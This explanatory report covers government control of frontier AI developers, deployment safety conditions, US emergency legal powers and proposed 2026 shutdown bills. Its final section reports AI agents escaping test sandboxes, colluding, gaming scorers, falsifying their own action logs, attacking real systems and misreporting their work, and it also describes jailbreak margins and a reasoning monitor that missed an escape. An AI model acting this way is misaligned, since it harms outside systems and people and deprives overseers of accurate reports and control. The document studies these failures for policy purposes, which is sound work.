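# Government control of frontier AI developers and the safety conditions attached to each deployment

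## What a deployment's safety conditions are and what government control means

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A deployment is the use of a model in one setting, with particular users, tools and safeguards. The same model can have many deployments, such as in a public chat service, a bank's software team, a government network and the developer's own research. Deployment-specific safety conditions, or conditions for short, are the requirements, decided before a deployment begins, that it must meet to count as safe. For example, the users may need vetting, or a second system may have to block certain requests. Developers currently set most of these conditions. Governments have begun to get involved, and some writers want them to take over the companies. Either way, governments would gain control of some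 or all of the conditions, possibly in the middle of an emergency.

### Why safety belongs to a model in a setting

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Suppose someone shows a model the source code of a hospital's booking system and asks where the security holes are. The answer would help the hospital's own engineers close the holes, but it would also help an extortion gang attack the hospital. Whether answering is safe depends on who is asking and what they can do next. The weights and the answer are identical in both cases, so no test of the weights alone could distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one.

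Some properties are part of a model's weights, so a model that tends to deceive its users or work around rules will do so in every deployment. But the damage it can do depends on what it can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put its models into more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its November successor did so in 3.1%. A model with Mythos 5's record might be tolerable in a well-sealed environment with nothing valuable nearby, but it would be a bad idea to run it on a machine that also holds a company's passwords.

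### One model, two sets of conditions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published at launch, describes them as two configurations of one model.

Fable was meant for the general public, so Anthropic added safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The check for cyberattacks has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which considers the probe's verdict and decides whether to block. In the chat apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the user gets a notice. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and work on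 building frontier models. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic knew that many of those blocked requests were harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company set the classifiers this way. A jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, often gets only slightly past the limit the classifiers enforce. If that limit is strict enough to block many harmless requests too, someone who gets slightly past it gains little. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable than for any earlier model, so ordinary programmers had harmless requests refused.

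Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* put the number of partners at roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. Vetting these partners largely took the place of the classifiers used on Fable. As a condition of using either model, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers for 30 days so that it could look for misuse.

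ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, shows the gap between the two. Anthropic reports that with safeguards off, the model managed to run arbitrary code on more than half of them. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after 27 turns on average. Safeguards face a harder test when people deliberately try to evade them. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. The safeguards were therefore strong but imperfect, which is a reason to keep monitoring as well as blocking.

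Each deployment's safety conditions are suited to particular users and their work, and the deployments can't be ranked from lax to strict. Fable has stronger safeguards than Mythos, but its wider access creates risks of its own. According to the *System Card*, general release introduced two risks that were absent when Anthropic limited its previous Mythos model to selected partners: a misbehaving model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, with the biology blocks off and the cyber blocks on.

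Most of these conditions are also separate from the model's weights. Anthropic judged that a well-resourced state, if it tried hard, could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biology capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. A lawful takeover raises a milder version of the same problem. A government that acquires the weights also gets any refusals trained into the model, but it gets the classifiers, vetting and monitoring only if someone transfers them and keeps them running.

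### The kinds of condition, and who sets them

There are roughly six kinds of safety condition. The division of labour below is typical of a commercial deployment, and most of the examples come from Fable and Mythos.

| Kind of condition | Example | Who usually sets it | Who usually checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only vetted organisations get Mythos | Developer, sometimes consulting the government | Developer's verification staff |
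| Permitted uses | No writing of software exploits with Fable | Developer, through its usage policy | Classifiers, then the developer's reviewers |
| Tools and network access | A coding agent with no route to the open internet | Customer; developer for its internal use | Customer's or developer's security staff |
| Safeguards | Classifiers, with fallback to a weaker model | Developer | Developer's own testers and outside evaluators |
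| Monitoring | 30-day retention of prompts and answers | Developer | Developer and cloud host, lately the customer too |
| Ability to switch off | Suspending one account, or a whole model | Developer for the model, customer for its own deployment | Whoever holds the switch |

The developer appears in nearly every row. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment, and the company's own staff run most of the tests. The UK institute and METR, an independent evaluator, test models before release, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested Fable's safeguards. Their findings inform the launch decision, but none of the three makes it.

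Applying a single requirement, such as the monitoring condition, can involve more than one company. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the condition by noting that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works, and no single message looks alarming. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, enforced the condition by making both models unavailable to each customer until they turned on data sharing.

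Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data with an outside company conflicted with privacy rules. Anthropic changed the retention requirement after talks with more than 100 business customers. Its September 2026 launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes a system in which the customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account and, by default, does any human review itself. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention.

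The people closest to the deployments knew something that Anthropic had not accounted for. They were also paying customers asking for less oversight by the developer, and OpenAI had announced a similar privacy scheme the month before. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to better knowledge and how much to competition. The interim arrangement temporarily removed one safeguard for the customers it covered.

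Other conditions also changed. From September, Fable 5.1 was allowed to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguard, and reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards equally robust. Fewer blocks could mean that the safeguards are more accurate or more permissive, and the count alone doesn't show which. The June conditions were out of date by November, so anyone who takes over a developer also takes over decisions that need constant revision.

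### The ladder of control

Nationalisation means government ownership of a company. It is the strongest form of government control, but a government can change a deployment's conditions with much less control.

The lowest level of government control is a right to information. In 2023 a US executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and an order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for officials to examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The second level requires developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model. At the third, the government compels terms by deciding which uses a developer must allow or forbid. At the fourth, it directs operations, for example by allocating the company's computing capacity or running secret development projects inside it. At the fifth, it owns the company.

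The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the same increase in government control into four stages: visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and hard nationalisation. Policy writers call growing government control without a change of owner "soft nationalisation". The reasoning is that governments want particular things from AI companies, such as early access, denial of access to rivals and a say over dangerous uses, and can get them without buying and running enormously valuable firms. A takeover would also raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly. The article therefore concludes that "the key battleground is no longer ownership but authority", in particular the authority to decide when a model is safe enough to release.

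Two proposals that Kim describes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* show how separate ownership of an AI company can be from authority over it. One would give the public nonvoting shares, which confer ownership but no authority. The other would give governments "golden shares", which require hardly any ownership but carry a veto when public safety is at stake. Only the golden shares would affect a safety condition. The Chinese government can also steer developers without owning them, through licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power. It therefore has less need to seize them, and The Cairo Review places it further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume.

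The United States has so far relied mostly on weaker forms of government control, with some improvised use of stronger ones. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws by early December. Some of the pressure for stronger control comes from the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the government should be able to block training runs or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, regards Amodei's plan as a way for large firms to impose costs that small ones can't bear.

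The ladder sorts powers, but governments may not climb it in order. The Cairo Review predicts gradual escalation, with hard nationalisation only after the lower stages fail or a crisis occurs. That seems right for a government that sees AI as one more strategic industry. A government that believed a model could slip beyond human control might consider the legal and financial obstacles minor.

### Loosening, tightening and blocked information

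A deployment's local decision-makers are the people who run it and see its details first-hand. They include the customer's engineers and, for most conditions, the developer's safety staff. A central authority is a government or international body that can direct many developers or sites from a distance. An override occurs when a central authority's decision replaces a local condition.

A loosening override allows more use than the local condition did. The Pentagon sought one in early 2026, when it pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use. A tightening override allows less use. For example, a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline for all users.

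Loosening a safety condition can make people safer. If a model is blocked from searching software for security flaws, lifting the block for a water company lets it find flaws in its own control software, though lifting it for every user would not make people safer. Tightening a condition can make people less safe, because it may take a tool away from defenders while attackers keep theirs, or send users to other models. The Cairo Review warns that discretionary American controls make Chinese open models more attractive. Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, its developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off.

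A third effect of central control can be that information stops reaching the people who need it, even though every written condition stays in place. The Fable and Mythos *System Card* contains a small example. Anthropic worried that an adversary might tamper with training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. Its limited view of how governments use its models made it harder to build realistic tests for one. No official had changed a condition, but the testers had less reason to be confident that the conditions were enough. Information can also fail to reach a government, which then learns too late about a training run or a jump in capability and has to make decisions with incomplete information.

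A condition fits a deployment when it prevents the serious harms that the deployment could cause, including spillover (harm to people outside it), and gives up no more useful work than that requires. The question about government control is whether conditions fit better or worse when a distant authority sets them. Such an authority knows less detail about the deployment, of the sort the banks had and Anthropic lacked. But unlike local people, it may have secret intelligence, concern for outsiders, and freedom from pressure to compete for customers.

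An emergency could strengthen the case for or against government control of a deployment's safety conditions. It leaves less time for testing and gives officials more reason to keep secrets, but it may also be when a company's private judgement is least adequate to the stakes. Loosening the conditions needs to be considered separately from tightening them, because loosening them hastily could release a weapon design that nobody can recall, whereas officials can usually reverse a hasty restriction, with some harm to those who relied on the model.

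The evidence comes from law, the developers' own record, the two American interventions of 2026, theories of delegation and accidents, the history and statistics of state control in other industries, and plans for government-run AI projects. The United States has not nationalised any frontier developer, and nationalisation was still only a proposal when *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for it at the end of October. The claims below about full ownership therefore rest on analogy.

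## What governments can legally order in an emergency

Congress has never passed a law saying when officials may change the safety conditions of an AI model. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, run under a framework the administration had still not published in October. For legal force, officials have to rely on older statutes about military production, foreign trade and government purchasing. The production laws mostly help a government get more use out of a model, while the trade laws can only restrict it.

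### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to secure supplies for the military. Presidents have since used it for much more than war. The Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists responses to hurricanes, the COVID-19 pandemic and a baby formula shortage among its uses.

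Under the US Defense Production Act, a priority order requires a company to fill the government's order before those of other customers. An allocation order controls the use of materials, services and facilities, so it could reserve a data centre's chips for one developer or take them away from another. Officials can also demand records, and the 2023 executive order on safety-test results relied on this power.

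The president has delegated these powers to cabinet departments, and the Pentagon can place a priority order without going to court. Commerce Department regulations normally give the company two or three weeks to accept or reject it, and only hours in some emergencies. Wilful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Act also protects companies from damages for complying with an order, so a developer that dropped a safeguard to comply might face less legal risk.

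Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use the Act to change a safety condition, and the dispute became public when the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. A company can object that it doesn't already make the product, or that the terms are unreasonable. But the statute lets the president require acceptance from anyone he finds capable of filling the order, and the exemption for products a company doesn't already supply is in Commerce Department regulations, which the department can rewrite. Dodge still thinks the government would lose.

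What the government can order depends largely on whether the model it wants already exists. An order for Mythos with its cyber safeguards already lifted would be for an existing product, and the argument would be about who may have it and for what. It is harder to order the removal of refusals trained into the weights, because that takes more training and produces a model that didn't exist before. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a thought experiment by jhallard, describes a government that gets an existing model on its own terms, finds that the next model itself refuses some military requests, and demands a retrained one. An order for steel can state the grade and tonnage, but the developer replies that the government can't properly specify the model it is ordering because nobody fully understands how a model's values and abilities are connected.

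The Act is also temporary. Its next expiry date was 30 September 2026, and any later order depends on a renewal by Congress.

### Export controls and emergency economic powers

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology under a 2018 law. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also notify a single company by letter that particular exports now need a licence. Such a letter can take effect at once, without public notice or a hearing. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering sales of its best AI chips to China and Russia. The law also exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, though a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

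An export control can stop foreigners from getting a model, including foreign employees in the United States. It can't directly require a developer to add or remove a classifier. But the Commerce Department can attach terms to a licence, so a developer may accept new safeguards to regain its foreign customers. Americans can lose access too, as they did after the June 2026 order.

It is less clear when using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers and only the answers leave. The US Commerce Department has traditionally treated renting out computing power as a service, and its export rules mostly don't cover services. That may be changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim rule on 16 November aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas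 data centres.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broader control over dealings with foreigners. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then order transactions blocked or property frozen if foreigners have an interest in them, and the order can take effect the day he signs it. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which he can do any number of times.

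This law would suit an order to cut off a hostile state's access to a model, but it is poorly suited to dealing with an American company whose own model has become dangerous. It gives officials no general power to run a business. It also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer whose product consists largely of text could try the same argument.

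### Exclusion from contracts, and outright seizure

The government can also refuse to buy. The defence secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems after finding in writing that it poses a supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The developer may keep its safety condition, but it loses those contracts and perhaps the business of contractors who don't want trouble with the Pentagon, which puts pressure on it to loosen the condition. The exclusion applies only to federal purchasing. In March, the Governor of California (2026) ordered the state's information security chief to review new federal designations of this kind, and state agencies can keep buying from a company if he finds its designation improper.

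A few statutes allow seizure. One from 1916 lets the president order military supplies from a manufacturer when the country is at war or war is imminent, and take immediate possession of the plant if the company refuses. A 1948 conscription law contains a similar power that doesn't require a war, but it covers only goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. Both require the government to pay compensation. Neither mentions software, and a court would have to decide whether a data centre is a "plant" and whether a trained model is something a plant produces. Taking possession of a developer's buildings wouldn't oblige its researchers to keep working there.

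Both laws take effect when the government places an order for goods. A president could use them to get a model that its developer won't supply, but they would be little use for making the developer stop. To do that, the president would have to claim a power that no statute grants, as Harry Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union failed to agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union put off its strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise. The companies refused to pay it unless they could increase prices by more than the government's price controls allowed, and the union called a strike for 9 April. Hours before it was due, Truman ordered Charles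 Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. He argued that a stoppage would put soldiers in danger.

Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills, but as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and left it free to choose another course, but Congress took no action.

Truman had other legal options. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have sought a court order delaying the strike for up to 80 days, but the union had already waited longer than that. The conscription law and the Defense Production Act, which then included a power to requisition property, both allowed seizures. The government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions of either law, and complained that the Defense Production Act's procedure was too slow for the crisis.

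The companies sued over Truman's seizure of their mills. A district judge ruled against the government at the end of April, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for the companies, six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president could issue such an order only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gave him the power. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act. Truman's role as commander in chief didn't entitle him to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought a president could keep military supplies flowing until Congress decided what to do. Truman gave the mills back, and the strike that followed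 lasted 53 days.

The government lost the 1952 steel seizure case, but by then it had held the mills for 55 days. In that time, officials in control of an AI model could copy its weights or remove its safeguards, and a later judgment couldn't undo either. While the steel case was pending, the Supreme Court barred Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer from changing any term of employment unless the companies and the union agreed. A court could protect a developer's safety conditions in the same way, by leaving officials in possession but forbidding changes, though that would be a mistake if the existing conditions had caused the emergency.

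### Jackson's three categories and a seized developer

Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on Congress's position. It is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the act. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already set out other ways to take property and Truman had followed none of them.

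Suppose a president believes an unreleased model is about to escape its developer's control, and orders the Commerce Secretary to take over the company's data centres and weights. He would first look for a statute that authorises the order, but the seizure laws would fit badly because he isn't ordering goods. He could then argue that Congress has never legislated about runaway AI systems, and that its silence leaves him room to act in the "zone of twilight", where the division of power between president and Congress is uncertain. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a president's suspension of legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements, but no such history exists for AI companies.

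The company would answer that Congress has already addressed the question, since it let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953 and limited the 1977 emergency law to foreign interests. That argument seems stronger, so a seizure without a new statute would probably fail in court, although judges might hesitate to block it if the danger were plain and a few days' delay could be fatal.

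Congress could quickly change the law on seizing an AI developer. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. Express authorisation would put a seizure in Justice Jackson's strongest category of presidential power, though the owners would still be entitled to compensation. jhallard assumes that a government with enough at stake will rewrite any law in its way.

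### The European Union and China

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

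The European Commission can tighten a condition while leaving the model on sale, which none of the American legal powers does directly. But its procedure of information requests, evaluation and dialogue suits a slow dispute better than an emergency, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

China relies on continuous supervision. Developers must file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and regulators can order changes or suspend the service. The Cairo Review also lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules, partnerships with state-owned firms and informal administrative guidance among the government's tools. Officials can therefore ask for a different safeguard without declaring an emergency. They also have a reason for restraint,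 because a developer that loses its best researchers to bureaucracy may fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

### The shutdown powers proposed in 2026

American politicians began drafting emergency powers for AI in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill summarized in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

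Two more proposals followed in November. California published a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the report's shutdown mechanism. Three members of the House announced the SAFE AI Act in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but have yet to release the bill's text.

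| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Court review | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Fast administrative hearing, then federal courts in Washington | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | A serious incident, such as loss of control | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | None reported | None reported |
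| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | The judge decides before any order | None reported |
| California's report (November) | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing human control | State officials | After the order takes effect; the developer can seek an injunction | No fixed date; officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed |
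| SAFE AI Act (November) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not yet announced | "Due process" promised, without details | Not yet announced |

The proposals differ most over whether a judge rules before or after the order is issued. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could only ask a judge to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. He has a point, since Commerce can currently act by letter. A developer would reply that an official who can shut down a model without convincing anyone will sometimes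 do it for bad reasons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order before having to justify it at a hearing. The order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use by its developer. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, so the Secretary could in effect require a particular safeguard before lifting a ban. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it passed, the imagined seizure of a developer on those grounds would clearly fall into Jackson's weakest category.

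None of the five includes a power to loosen a safety condition. The FRONTIER Act would also do little about dangerous uses by the government itself, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity". The main emergency power might therefore not cover an agency that had obtained a model with fewer safeguards.

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, a July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the bill's triggers as unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or does $100 million of damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from monitoring, and loss of control. These must happen outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began inside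 an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model.

A legal power to order a model shut down is useless if the developer can't carry out the order. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California would require developers to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and user access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. The state would intervene only if the developer could not or would not act, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Al Bayan acknowledges that copies already running on outside servers would be hard to stop.

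Only one of the year's bills would routinely let officials set conditions before a release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a new model. According to MeriTalk, the developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

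By early December none of these proposals had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and the FRONTIER Act was under revision, possibly without its Republican co-author. California's recommendations need the state legislature's approval, which the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to seek. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but their majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

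The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in October that people were discussing AI emergencies before agreeing on how to limit emergency powers. It was mainly concerned about state governors, because many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made threat, and a declaration can let the governor suspend regulations or commandeer private property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's supreme court and Pennsylvania's voters curbed such powers only after governors had used them. Cato wants legislatures to define in advance what justifies a declaration, for example by requiring findings from technical experts independent of the company involved. Under its proposal, a declaration would lapse within about 14 days unless the legislature approved it, each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence, and commandeering property would be prohibited.

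These limits would still let a governor act in the first hours of a crisis, so the need for speed is a weak argument against them. The FRONTIER Act meets some of them by requiring written findings and expiry dates, but the Secretary only has to inform Congress, which gets no vote on a renewal. California's plan has no fixed expiry. An official who has just shut down a model and fears blame for the next disaster has little reason to declare the danger over, and under that plan the developer would have to go to court to force him to declare it.

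## How well developers keep their own safety conditions

Until Congress passes one of those bills, developers will keep setting most safety conditions themselves, so government control has to be compared with what they actually do. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 both companies held back models they could have sold, but they also ran tests that they wrongly thought were sealed off from the outside world.

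### Models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to its Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic restricted access because of these abilities, not because the model behaved worse than earlier ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, reports that in coding tests where the testers wrote the start of the model's answer, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

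Some people object to this kind of restraint on safety grounds. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. If only a developer and its chosen partners can use the best model, they gain power over everyone else. On this view, delay appeals mainly to people worried about human misuse over the next few weeks or months. A model withheld from the public may also still be used inside the company, where it can cause accidents.

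OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, a day before its developer conference. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI faced a trade-off, because a model that gives up less easily on hard tasks may also be more willing to exceed its instructions.

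The GPT-6.1 Astra case is fairly good evidence for local judgement. An official checking for bioweapons knowledge or catastrophic cyberattacks might have passed the model, since none of its reported faults was of that kind. But customers also don't want a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly overlapped with its safety standard.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described three delays. Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial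 because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work.

Investors didn't seem to mind the pause. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence of the eventual cost, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread that weekend.

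### Tests with a way out

When developers test a model's hacking ability, they usually switch off its cyber safeguards, because they want to see everything it can do. They rely on isolation instead. If the isolation fails, there may be little else to stop the model from attacking other people's computers.

On 8 July OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them contacted each other through shared internal infrastructure. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

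The attack usually started when agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. The benchmark's makers hadn't intended any of the tasks to be impossible. The agents seem to have been looking for information about the scoring more than for the answers. They were trying to get past a check on their methods, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built one. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

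OpenAI's condition was sensible, but the test didn't meet it. The people running the test knew it best and still missed both the faulty tasks and the shared channel. A government official less familiar with the test is unlikely to have spotted them either, but could have required an outside check of the isolation before the run.

OpenAI tightened its controls in August, but on 20 September a research model in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had designed to be offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later.

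Anthropic had similar failures. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The July review missed some runs, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR.

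In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

Anthropic also found that Fable's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. In this respect the public was better protected against the company's product than against its tests. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

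This can happen to government testers too. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

A milder group of cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around restrictions on data or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal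 information but not submitting forms. The condition itself was therefore incomplete, whereas the conditions in the hacking tests were adequate as written.

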